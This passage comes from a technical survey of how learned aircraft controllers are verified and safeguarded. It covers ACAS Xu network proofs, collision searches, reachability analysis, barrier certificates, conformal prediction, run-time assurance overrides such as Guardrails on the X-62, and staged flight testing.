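The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which issues instructions to turn. Its developers had calculated the best instruction for each situation and stored the results in a table of over two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is necessary. The previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

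Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a stated property. It represents each neuron by two variables, its values before and after the $\max(0,\cdot)$ operation. At first it doesn't require these values to satisfy the operation. It solves the remaining linear equations, then corrects pairs of values that don't match, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after five attempts to correct it. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others as on or off. If the search eliminates every case without finding a counterexample, the property holds.

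In this way Katz and colleagues proved, for 42 networks, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex also proved a property of the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder was distant and much slower. It did so for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. A third property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring instruction under similar conditions, failed on 35 networks. The counterexamples were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous instruction, and they showed that the requirement was badly chosen.

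The proofs also depend on the verification software being correct. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee a correct result. Mistakes remain enough of a concern that the 2025 competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

### Collisions despite correct commands

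Each of these properties concerns a single decision. A network that commands a turn when an intruder is ahead may still do so too late, or stop commanding it a second later. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network and the aircraft's motion together over time.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each instruction immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from collisions, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided these into about 1.27 million small sets of positions, speeds and headings. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and checked whether the network would have given the instruction that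 led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart, outside the system's range. Rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid kept the number of network runs finite.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters without rounding confirmed that they were real failures of the original networks. In one, a faster intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving out of its path, and the system turned the aircraft back into that path. In another, the instruction changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's bearing had passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause.

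Random simulation also found collisions, but missed the more surprising ones. With both aircraft staying at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average. The fastest aircraft to collide in 150 million encounters was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs, so it would apply to a real aircraft only if engineers built the rounding into its software. The analysis also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof does not rule out a collision between checks. A more conservative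 calculation could close this gap. The collisions Bak and Tran found are firmer evidence than the proof, but they come from an early prototype and don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

### Following a set of states through a flight

Most current tools work forwards from a set of possible aircraft states. They bound the commands the network could give in any of those states, then use the equations of motion to calculate a set containing every state the aircraft could reach before the next command. They repeat this for each later command. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every flight from the starting set is safe for the period covered.

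Small overestimates can ruin this calculation. The three-neuron roll controller from the discussion of test coverage commands $u=-x$ at small bank angles $x$. If it updates every 0.1 seconds, the next bank angle is $x+0.1u=0.9x$, so a range of 8 to 10 degrees shrinks to 7.2 to 9. A tool that treats $x$ and $u$ as separate intervals also combines a bank of 10 degrees with the command for 8, and a bank of 8 with the command for 10. It calculates a range of 7 to 9.2, which is wider than the original. After five seconds the calculated range is about 235 degrees wide, while the true range is about 0.01 degrees wide. Better tools therefore use set representations that track how the state and the command vary together.

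*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on twelve problems. Five of the problems show the range of results.

| System under neural control | State variables | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, one could not |
| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found violations |
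| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous instruction | 10 s | Proved for two of four starting climb rates |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 s | Three tools proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved for the full starting set |

The quadrotor's controller has three layers of 64 neurons and must bring the aircraft to within six centimetres of a height of one metre. The proof covers starting positions within 0.4 metres of a reference point in each direction, and velocities up to 0.4 metres per second along each axis. One tool completed the proof in 33 seconds. Another divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. A third succeeded only after the starting ranges were made a hundred times narrower. Every flight in the problem begins level and without rotation, so the proofs do not cover recovery from a gust that has already tilted the aircraft.

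In the collision-avoidance problem, the pilot may choose among several accelerations in response to most instructions. The tools fixed this choice in advance, and the result in the table assumes the pilot always takes the middle value. When the pilot always took the worst value, the proof held for only one of the four starting climb rates.

No controller in the comparison had more than a thousand neurons. Tools that analyse a network alone are tested on far larger ones. The 2025 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, though not every tool could necessarily solve that problem. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next round for July 2026, but the results do not appear to have been published yet. Sasaki and colleagues found that the set of closed-loop problems solved had hardly changed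 since 2025, though one tool had become considerably faster.

Engineers can make verification easier by training a controller with it in mind. One of the twelve problems has two networks that steer a small robot around an obstacle. One network learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The same tool took 412 seconds to verify the first and just over two seconds to verify the second.

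### Learned certificates

Following sets of states step by step proves safety only for a limited period. A certificate can remove the time limit. One common kind is a barrier function, $B(x)$, which gives each state a number. It must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. The third condition is

$$\dot B(x)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0\quad\text{wherever } B(x)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes as the aircraft flies, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. $B$ may fall while it is well above zero, but not once it reaches zero, so the aircraft never enters an unsafe state.

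The three-neuron roll controller has a simple certificate. Suppose that the aircraft follows its roll command perfectly, starts within 30 degrees of level and must never bank beyond 50. Let $B(x)=50^2-x^2$, where $x$ is the bank angle and $u$ is the commanded roll rate, so that $\dot B=-2xu$. Up to 50 degrees on either side, the network always rolls the aircraft towards level, so $x$ and $u$ have opposite signs. $B$ therefore starts positive and never falls, which proves the limit for a flight of any length. For a limit of 70 degrees, the corresponding function $70^2-x^2$ fails the check because at 70 degrees of right bank the network rolls the aircraft further over at 20 degrees per second, and the function falls at 2,800 per second.

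For a more complicated aircraft, nobody can guess a suitable function, so researchers train a second network to serve as $B$, sometimes training it together with the controller. A verifier then searches for states that break the three conditions. Researchers add any it finds to the training data and repeat the process until $B$ passes or time runs out. The training doesn't need to guarantee that $B$ is correct, because the verifier checks the result.

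That check takes a lot of computing time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested certificates for a satellite approaching another in orbit, a problem with six state variables. Checking a certificate with two layers of eight neurons took 50 seconds, and checking one with four layers of eight took 253 seconds. The check of a certificate with eight layers of sixteen neurons had not finished after two hours.

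They instead check the certificate during operation. At every step, a monitor uses the equations of motion and known limits on thrust to calculate a region that contains all the states the satellite could reach within a set time. If this region includes unsafe states, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the boundary that the satellite could reach. The monitor needs no access to the controller. Even when looking 20 seconds ahead, a check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between commands.

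The monitor also found violations in the certificate that the full check could not settle. It raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated runs when looking four seconds ahead, and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that a condition fails somewhere the satellite could reach, not that the satellite was about to become unsafe. Frequent warnings could still make a system unusable if each one triggers a backup controller. Henzinger and colleagues point out that if the satellite is already close to the boundary, a backup may not have enough time to work. Checking during operation makes larger certificates practical, but the engineer no longer knows before the flight that the certificate will hold throughout.

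Barrier functions can also correct unsafe commands in flight, which is one way to build run-time assurance.

### A statistical guarantee for an F-16's throttle

Some methods give up certainty in exchange for wider use. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained a network to control airspeed in an F-16 simulation. They wrote the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at particular times:

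$$\mathbf G_{[T-W,\,T]}\left(\left|\frac{V-s}{s}\right|\le\tau\right).$$

Here $V$ is the airspeed, $s$ the commanded speed and $T$ the end of the flight. The operator $\mathbf G$ means "at all times in this interval". With $\tau=0.05$ and $W=10$ seconds, an aircraft told to fly at 500 feet per second must stay between 475 and 525 for the last ten seconds.

A safety filter predicted the airspeed at the next step with a simple linear formula and used conformal prediction to set a margin of error from past prediction errors. For example, if engineers have 99 recorded errors and accept a 30% chance of a miss, as Beirami and Islam did, they use the 70th smallest error as the margin. The next true value then has at least a 70% probability of falling within this margin of the prediction, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the recorded data. The filter looked six steps ahead and,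 where possible, chose throttle settings that would meet the requirement across the whole margin.

The hardest test used a different aerodynamic model, noisy sensors, delays and a sudden change in the commanded speed. To pass, a flight had to keep its speed within 2% for the last five seconds. The network alone passed in 12 of 20 flights. Adding a simpler filter that limited how fast the throttle could change raised this to 15, and adding the conformal filter raised it to 19. With 19 passes in 20 flights, the true success rate could still be as low as 75% at 95% confidence, so the conformal filter's advantage over the simpler one could be due to chance.

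The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It allows a 30% chance of a miss at each of six steps, which could add up to more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing about all six together. The recorded errors also came from flights under normal conditions, whereas the hardest test deliberately changed those conditions. Engineers can widen the margin to allow for moderate changes, but they must first assume how large those changes will be. The simulation tracked only airspeed and engine power, with the aircraft otherwise fixed in straight and level flight.

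A conformal guarantee is an average even when all its assumptions hold, so 70% of predictions can be correct overall while every prediction made in a rare, strong gust is wrong. A proof holds everywhere in its region. But conformal prediction needs no equations of motion and works with data from real flights, so engineers can use it where a proof isn't feasible.

### What a proof leaves open

Every closed-loop proof depends on a model of the aircraft. A proof based on the faulty Delft simulator, which made turning too difficult, would not have applied to the real aircraft. Small differences in a model can also reverse the result. In one problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a pendulum's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the controller met its requirement, but the fourth assumed that the command changed continuously and found a violation. Engineers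 can allow for uncertainty by giving quantities such as mass or drag a range of values, but each range enlarges the calculated sets and makes the proof harder to complete.

Sensors are harder to model, especially cameras. No equation gives the exact image that an aircraft's camera will record from a given position. One problem in the 2025 competition involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Researchers trained a second network to generate similar images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, then joined it to the controller. This reduces the input from an image to four numbers. But a proof about the combined network covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would not cover a wet taxiway if the generator cannot produce images of one.

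Finally, a verification tool proves only the properties that someone has written down. The Delft controller swung its rudder continually, and it could have done so within proven limits on bank, altitude and load. An engineer can write a limit on how often the rudder may reverse in level flight and try to prove that the controller obeys it, but only after someone has noticed the behaviour.

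## Overriding the controller when it approaches a limit

Run-time assurance places a simpler, separately checked system between the learned controller and the aircraft. This system monitors the flight and overrides the controller when the aircraft comes too close to a limit. Engineers then don't have to predict every manoeuvre the controller may have learned, but they do have to show that the system intervenes early enough and flies the aircraft safely.

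### From ground-collision avoidance to learned controllers

The idea of overriding the controller near a limit is older than learned flight control. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, as Singletary and colleagues describe it, predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It responds the same way whether the pilot has blacked out from high g-forces, is disoriented or has made a mistake.

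A learned controller can take the pilot's place in this arrangement. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with its limits, a backup controller flies a trusted manoeuvre such as a level turn, and a decision rule determines which commands reach the aircraft. Engineers can write requirements for these three parts and trace the code to those requirements, which they cannot do for the learned controller.

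The main published standard for this design is F3269, from the standards body ASTM International. Its first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, F3269-21, applies to aircraft systems more generally and has "run-time assurance" in its title. It calls the untrusted component a complex function and surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that checks incoming data. ASTM reviews its standards at least every five years, so an applicant should check whether a newer edition has replaced F3269-21 and which edition the approving authority accepts. Following the standard does not by itself make an aircraft airworthy.

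### Safe sets and the barrier constraint

The wingman in the earlier example had to stay 100 feet from its leader and could reduce its closing speed by only 10 feet per second every second, so it could be within its limit and still be certain to break it. If it is $d$ feet away and closing at $v$ feet per second, it needs $v^2/20$ feet to stop closing. The separation it has to spare is therefore

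$$B=d-100-\frac{v^2}{20}.$$

The safe set contains every state from which the aircraft can still stay within its limits. Here, those are the states with $B\ge 0$. A wingman 200 feet away and closing at 40 feet per second has 20 feet to spare ($B=20$), so it is in the safe set. At 60 feet per second, $B$ is −80, so the wingman is outside the set.

The override has to make the safe set invariant, which means that an aircraft starting inside it never leaves. If $x(t)$ is the aircraft's state at time $t$ and $S$ is the set, the condition is

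$$x(0)\in S\ \Rightarrow\ x(t)\in S\ \text{ for all } t\ge 0 .$$

No controller can do this for the set of all states with at least 100 feet of separation, because in some of those states the wingman is closing too fast to stop in time. A controller can do it for the smaller set. Full braking keeps $B$ constant until the wingman stops closing, so a wingman that starts full braking while $B$ is positive or zero always stays at least 100 feet away.

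$B$ is also a barrier function, like the certificates that engineers use to prove a finished controller safe. In run-time assurance, the barrier condition restricts each command $u$ during the flight:

$$\dot B(x,u)+\kappa B(x)\ge 0 .$$

In words, $B$ may fall by at most a fraction $\kappa$ of its present value per second. Let $a$ be the commanded change in closing speed, in feet per second every second, with positive values for closing faster. For the wingman, $\dot B=-v(1+a/10)$, and with $\kappa=0.5$ the constraint becomes

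$$a\le 10\left(\frac{0.5\,B}{v}-1\right).$$

When $B$ is zero, this allows only full braking, $a=-10$.

### Switching, latching, adjusting and blending

The simplest override is a switch. It passes on every command from the network until $B$ falls to a threshold, then gives the backup full control. It returns control to the network when $B$ rises to a second threshold, which should be higher than the first, or the switch may flip back and forth many times a second.

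A latching override never returns control to the learned controller. This suits a backup that ends the flight, such as a parachute. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a simulated six-rotor drone with an override that could stop the rotors and open a parachute, but only once. The drone had to fly a planned route inside a box-shaped geofence, and without the override, random winds would have carried it outside about a quarter of the time.

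A drone flying fast towards the geofence can be more likely to cross it than one hovering slightly closer, so opening the parachute at a fixed distance is a poor rule. Lazarus and colleagues instead trained the decision rule by reinforcement learning. The penalty was 1 point for leaving the geofenced area and $\alpha$ points for opening the parachute, so with $\alpha=0.2$ the best rule is roughly to open it when the chance of leaving exceeds 20%. They limited the rule to a weighted sum of distances, speeds and wind, because people can check a weighted sum more easily than a neural network.

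Training failed at first because the parachute opened on every simulated flight, so the algorithm had no completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues concluded that the random starting weights were the likely cause. Trying actions at random can also cause this, since even a 1% chance of opening the parachute at each step makes it almost certain to open within 500 steps, but changing how often the algorithm did so made no difference. They solved the problem by estimating the starting weights from flights that used the fixed-distance rule. In their tests, the trained rule gave a consistently better balance between staying inside the geofence and avoiding unnecessary parachute landings. They tested it on only one route, and the simulated parachute affected only vertical motion, so the results are weak evidence about a real parachute drifting in wind. There is also no proof that the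 trained rule will act in time.

A third method changes the network's command by the least amount that satisfies the barrier constraint. If $u_{\text{net}}$ is the command from the network, the override solves

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{net}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot B(x,u)+\kappa B(x)\ge 0 .$$

A command that already satisfies the constraint passes through unchanged. The drawback is that the computer has to calculate how $B$ changes with every part of the aircraft's state. This is easy for the wingman, but takes a lot of computation when $B$ comes from a simulation of a manoeuvring aircraft.

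Singletary and colleagues avoided this calculation in Guardrails, the system they flew on the X-62 VISTA, the modified F-16. It blends the incoming command $u_{\text{in}}$ with the backup's command:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{in}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)} .$$

Here $h$ is the margin and $\lambda$ is the backup's share of the authority. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.01 per foot, the backup has 5% of the authority with 300 feet of margin, half with 69 feet, and full control when there is no margin.

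The methods behave differently if the network commands the wingman to accelerate at 5 feet per second squared while it is already closing at 40 feet per second. The table gives the command that each method sends to the aircraft, with the switch set to act when the margin reaches zero and $\beta$ set to 0.01.

| Distance from leader | Margin $B$ | Switching | Least adjustment | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
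| 400 feet | 220 feet | +5 | +5 | +3.3 |
| 260 feet | 80 feet | +5 | 0 | −1.7 |
| 200 feet | 20 feet | +5 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| 180 feet | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Switching leaves the network's commands unchanged for longest, then intervenes abruptly. Blending intervenes gradually and needs little calculation, but it also weakens harmless commands. A latching override would match the switching column, but once it took over, it would keep control for the rest of the flight.

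### How Guardrails works

Guardrails receives the pilot's commands for roll rate and load factor. Its backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction is shorter. A level turn keeps the aircraft away from an altitude floor or ceiling, and turning round takes it away from a geofence. At true airspeed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, the radius of the turn is

$$R=\frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi},$$

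where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 knots and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 4,600 feet.

From the aircraft's present state $x$, Guardrails predicts this turn and finds the smallest margin along it. Let $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ be the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup, and $T$ the length of the prediction. The margin used for blending is

$$h_I(x)=\min\left\{h_b\bigl(\varphi_b(T,x)\bigr),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\bigl(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\bigr)\right\}.$$

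The first term checks that the aircraft finishes the turn in a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. The second is the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. If $h_I$ is at least zero, the aircraft is in the safe set because the backup can still keep it safe. Working out the full safe set of a complicated aircraft in advance takes far too much computing, but this calculation only predicts one manoeuvre from the present state, which is quick.

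The prediction uses a simplified aircraft model with eight variables: three angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor. The model treats the aircraft as a point, assumes zero angle of attack and sideslip, and neglects wind. Singletary and colleagues proved that blending keeps the modelled aircraft inside the safe set whatever the pilot commands, but this guarantee applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that the model is accurate.

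### Fourteen tests on the X-62

In September 2024, Guardrails passed all fourteen of its test points over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base. To test the altitude limits, the pilot started about midway between the floor and the ceiling, then tried to push through the ceiling and then the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. The backup never took full control, and its share of control fell quickly when the pilot turned away from the limit.

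In a geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence, then resisted the pilot's attempts to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds. In another test, the pilot approached the fence and the altitude floor together. In a third, he kept trying for ten minutes to break the geofence, floor and load limits.

Only the measured load factor exceeded its limits, by fractions of a g. The model assumed that the load would approach the commanded value without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshot. Singletary and colleagues suggest a better model of the actuators, as well as a tighter limit on the command.

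Fourteen passes alone would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 19% per test. The flights are more convincing than that figure suggests, because a skilled pilot was trying to defeat the system and there is a mathematical proof of why he should fail. The proof applies equally to commands from a network, but no learned controller flew in these tests, so they provide no evidence about how a network behaves when the system overrides its commands or gives control back.

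### Wrong models and wrong measurements

Wind is the clearest gap in the Guardrails model. At 300 knots and 60 degrees of bank, an aircraft heading straight for a geofence needs about 14 seconds to turn parallel to it. In that time, a 50-knot wind blowing towards the fence would carry the aircraft about 1,200 feet further than predicted. Guardrails repeatedly updates its prediction from the aircraft's latest position, so it would account for some of the drift and intervene sooner. But once the backup has full control, it has no stronger manoeuvre available. Engineers could include a measured wind in the prediction or add a margin for the strongest wind in the operating domain.

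The override also needs correct measurements. The Delft interceptor, the fixed-wing aircraft with the oscillating rudder, steered away from a moving virtual target in two of eight real flights, and the pilots aborted both. Van Hamersveld's team attribute this to position and range estimates that had drifted far beyond anything in training. An override using the same estimates could be equally wrong, so it should have its own sensors or a way to check shared ones.

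*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for a landing aircraft. A network locates points such as the runway's corners in a camera image and estimates its own error for each one. On images unlike the training data, the network can make a large error but estimate a small one. The check therefore finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit all the points, calculates where those points should then appear, and rejects the result if the mismatch is too large. Four corners provide eight coordinates and the fit has six unknowns, which leaves only two spare measurements to reveal an error. The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to reject a faulty signal. It would miss errors that are consistent with each other, for example if the network mistook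 a parallel taxiway of the same shape for the runway.

### Dangers outside the monitored limits

An override enforces only the limits it monitors. In some of the Guardrails flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. The system did not control airspeed, so an aircraft could have stayed within its altitude, load and geofence limits while slowing towards a stall.

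Quadrotors have a similar problem, because overrides usually limit their position or tilt but not their rotation rates or motor speeds. A quadrotor well inside its geofence can therefore oscillate until it loses control. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, looked for a warning of this in the motor speeds. A system close to instability takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so each measurement is more like the one before it. The correlation between neighbouring measurements is about 0.5 if a disturbance shrinks by half from one to the next, and about 0.99 if it shrinks by only 1%. At a correlation of 1, the disturbance no longer dies away.

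In tests on data from four real quadrotors, including 91 losses of control, the detector gave warnings up to 0.9 seconds in advance. Many of the failures came from a deliberately extreme manoeuvre, a spin of 2,000 degrees per second, but the same settings also detected uncontrolled climbs on other quadrotors. A single correlation gave too many false alarms, so the detector combines several. It needs no model of the aircraft and no data from earlier crashes, which makes it a useful addition to an override. It cannot predict a collision or a sudden motor failure, and it still needs a backup that can recover the aircraft in under a second.

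### Conflicting limits

Two limits can each be reasonable but impossible to satisfy together. A level turn at bank angle $\phi$ requires a load factor of $1/\cos\phi$, so a limit of 4 g restricts the bank to about 75 degrees. At 300 knots, the tightest level turn then has a radius of about 2,050 feet. An aircraft flying at that speed straight towards a geofence 1,500 feet away cannot make a level turn without exceeding the load limit or crossing the geofence. In one X-62 test the aircraft banked to 75 degrees, where level flight requires 3.9 g, only about 0.1 g below a 4 g limit.

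The solution is to predict the backup manoeuvre with every limit in force, so that the override detects the geofence while a 4 g turn can still avoid it. Guardrails takes the smallest of the margins, which works if one manoeuvre can satisfy all the limits. The margins must also be in comparable units. Ranking a margin of 100 feet against one of two seconds requires deciding how many feet are as urgent as one second.

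A level turn would be a poor backup if another aircraft were flying alongside. Singletary and colleagues propose an evasive manoeuvre for that case but have not flown one. Separate overrides for traffic and terrain could conflict, with one commanding a descent while the other commands a climb. Engineers should decide in advance which limit takes priority if no manoeuvre can satisfy them all. For example, it is usually better to exceed 4 g for a second than to hit the ground.

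### Needless intervention and unfinished tasks

An override that intervenes too early makes the aircraft less useful. Guardrails became active relatively far from the altitude floor. Near the altitude limits, it also made the aircraft bounce gently up and down while the pilot pushed against it, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more authority near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues chose to leave the pilot more control.

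Changing $\beta$ alone does not remove this trade-off. With $\beta$ at 0.01 per foot, the backup gets half the authority at 69 feet. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.005 raises this to 139 feet, so the backup interferes earlier. Raising $\beta$ to 0.02 lowers it to 35 feet, which gives the pilot more freedom but makes the final intervention more abrupt.

An override can also stop the aircraft from completing its task. If the override holds the aircraft parallel to a geofence and the destination lies beyond the fence, the aircraft breaks no limit but will never arrive. The override may keep blocking the network's commands to turn towards the destination until the fuel runs out. This could count as a single intervention, so testers should record how long each intervention lasts as well as how many there are.

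### What happens when the network gets control back

After an override, the backup may return control to the network while the aircraft is banked steeply, flying slowly, or heading away from the goal. If the network's training did not include such states, its next commands could be poor even though the override worked as intended.

Networks with internal memory have a further difficulty. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied it in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. A drone had to cross a 20-metre square among ten moving aircraft. It could see at most three of them at a time, and it received the direction of its destination for only half a second in every 4.5 seconds. Memory was essential for this task, since a network without it reached the destination only about 10% of the time,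 even when there were only three other aircraft.

In the experiments, a supervisor took over the steering, usually for one or two seconds. Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with the override and once without. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or in the next 1.5 seconds, so that collisions caused by the override would not be attributed to the network. In 15% of the remaining pairs, the aircraft collided after the standard network regained control, but did not collide in the flight without the override. In 23%, the flight with the override failed and the one without it succeeded.

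Part of the harm came from the drone's changed position and part from its changed memory. To separate the two, the team inserted the memory of an interrupted network into an identical drone that had flown undisturbed. This alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. The altered memory changes the drone's commands, which change its path and therefore its next observations, and these alter the memory again. When both networks received identical observations after the override, the difference between their memories faded faster.

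The length of each override mattered more than the total time under override. The table, from a separate experiment, shows how often an interruption turned a successful mission into a failure.

| Pattern of overrides | Total time | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 30% |
| Two of 1 second | 2 seconds | 37% |
| Three of 1 second | 3 seconds | 35% |
| One of 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 48% |

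Erasing the network's memory at handback increased collisions because the network also lost useful information about the traffic. Adding information about the override to the network's inputs helped. Conrad and colleagues added one input showing whether a supervisor had replaced the last command and another giving the command the network had proposed. The best designs, which used separate processing for these inputs, reduced collisions after handback by 74% and lost missions by 69%, without harming uninterrupted flights. Training with overrides was not enough on its own, since the standard network's training also included them.

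The improvement was less consistent when the supervisor reacted to danger, as a real one would. In one experiment, it took over if another aircraft came within two metres and returned control once every other aircraft was more than three metres away. When the supervisor took over every time this condition was met, one of the new designs still lost about 47% of missions, little better than the standard network, while the best lost about 24%. These results come from a two-dimensional simulation with slow-moving aircraft, and the team recommends more training runs to confirm them. They are good evidence that returning control to the learned controller needs its own tests, but the percentages would not apply to a real aircraft.

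A much simpler kind of history also caused trouble in the Delft aircraft. An early version of its network received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In training, this number could never exceed the time limit for an episode. In flight tests, however, the controller ran continuously while a person switched its authority on and off, so the clock kept counting during human control and soon passed every value used in training. Van Hamersveld and colleagues report that the controller's behaviour then became unpredictable. They removed the input, which had not helped the network make decisions anyway.

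Other inputs to the same network need similar care. The network receives three sets of readings taken half a second apart, so for the first second after a handover, some were taken while the human was flying. It also receives its own previous command, which may differ from what the control surfaces did during an override. Engineers can restart clocks and fill these inputs with the commands the aircraft actually followed. They can also keep the backup in control until every input is back within its training range, if the backup can fly safely for that long.

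## Flight testing in stages

Simulation searches, proofs and many overrides depend on a model of the aircraft, and flight tests show where that model is wrong. Nobody knows in advance how a learned controller will respond to the differences between the model and the real aircraft. Testers therefore replace the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time, so that any unexpected behaviour has few possible causes and does little damage.

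### The order of tests

| Stage | What is new | What permits the next stage | What stops the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The controller flies a model of the aircraft | It meets its success and safety targets, and a search finds no unacceptable failure | A broken hard limit |
| Real flight computer, simulated aircraft | Real delays, message formats and computing load | Commands arrive on time and flights match the software simulation | A late or wrong command |
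| Flight at a safe height, virtual objects | Real air, sensors and control surfaces | Flights stay within the range that simulation predicted | A safety trip, a pilot's takeover or too little height left |
| Flight with real objects | Real ground or aircraft, which the sensors must detect | Results hold as the separation shrinks in steps | Separation below the minimum for that step, or lost position data |
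| Wider conditions | More wind, weight, speed or faults, one at a time | Each successful step extends the operating domain | Results outside the predicted range |

The test team should set numerical values for the last two columns before the first flight, because a team that has just seen disappointing results may be tempted to call them close enough.

In the second stage, engineers often feed a flight computer recorded sensor data and check that it responds in time. The recording doesn't change in response to the controller's commands, so this test reveals little about feedback. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) instead connected the flight processor to a simulator that responded to every command. Their learned controller chose where a small satellite should point its sensor while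 keeping the Sun out of view.

The team ran thousands of tests in a simple software simulation, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight that also included the board controlling the satellite's attitude. The processor tests showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. They also exposed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated. The team could still correct both problems before the flight test.

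In orbit, the satellite's attitude was usually within five degrees of the simulation. The team ran these simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate than that it can predict a flight in advance. A satellite is also easier to model than an aircraft in gusty air.

In the third stage, the ground, obstacle or opponent is virtual, existing only in the data that the controller receives. The aircraft can hit it without damage if there is enough real height below. Suppose a drone is falling at 10 metres per second when it reaches a virtual ground 50 metres up. If the autopilot takes one second to react and two more to stop the descent at a steady rate, the drone loses another 20 metres and stops 30 metres above the real ground.

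### Safety trips and reduced envelopes

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which an aircraft may fly. Testers start with a small part of the envelope and gradually test more of it. For an airframe that can take 4 g, they might begin at 2 g and end the test automatically at 2.5 g. The margin between that cutoff and the airframe's limit has to cover any further increase in load while the aircraft recovers.

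The X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that also carried the Guardrails software, has an elaborate version of this protection. According to The Air Current, its safety trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

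A trip ends the test point, but an override such as Guardrails can correct the controller and let it continue. Hobbs and colleagues prefer correction for this reason, especially near the limits, where they expect the most useful data. The advantage of a trip is that it leaves a clear record, because the learned controller flew the aircraft only until the trip.

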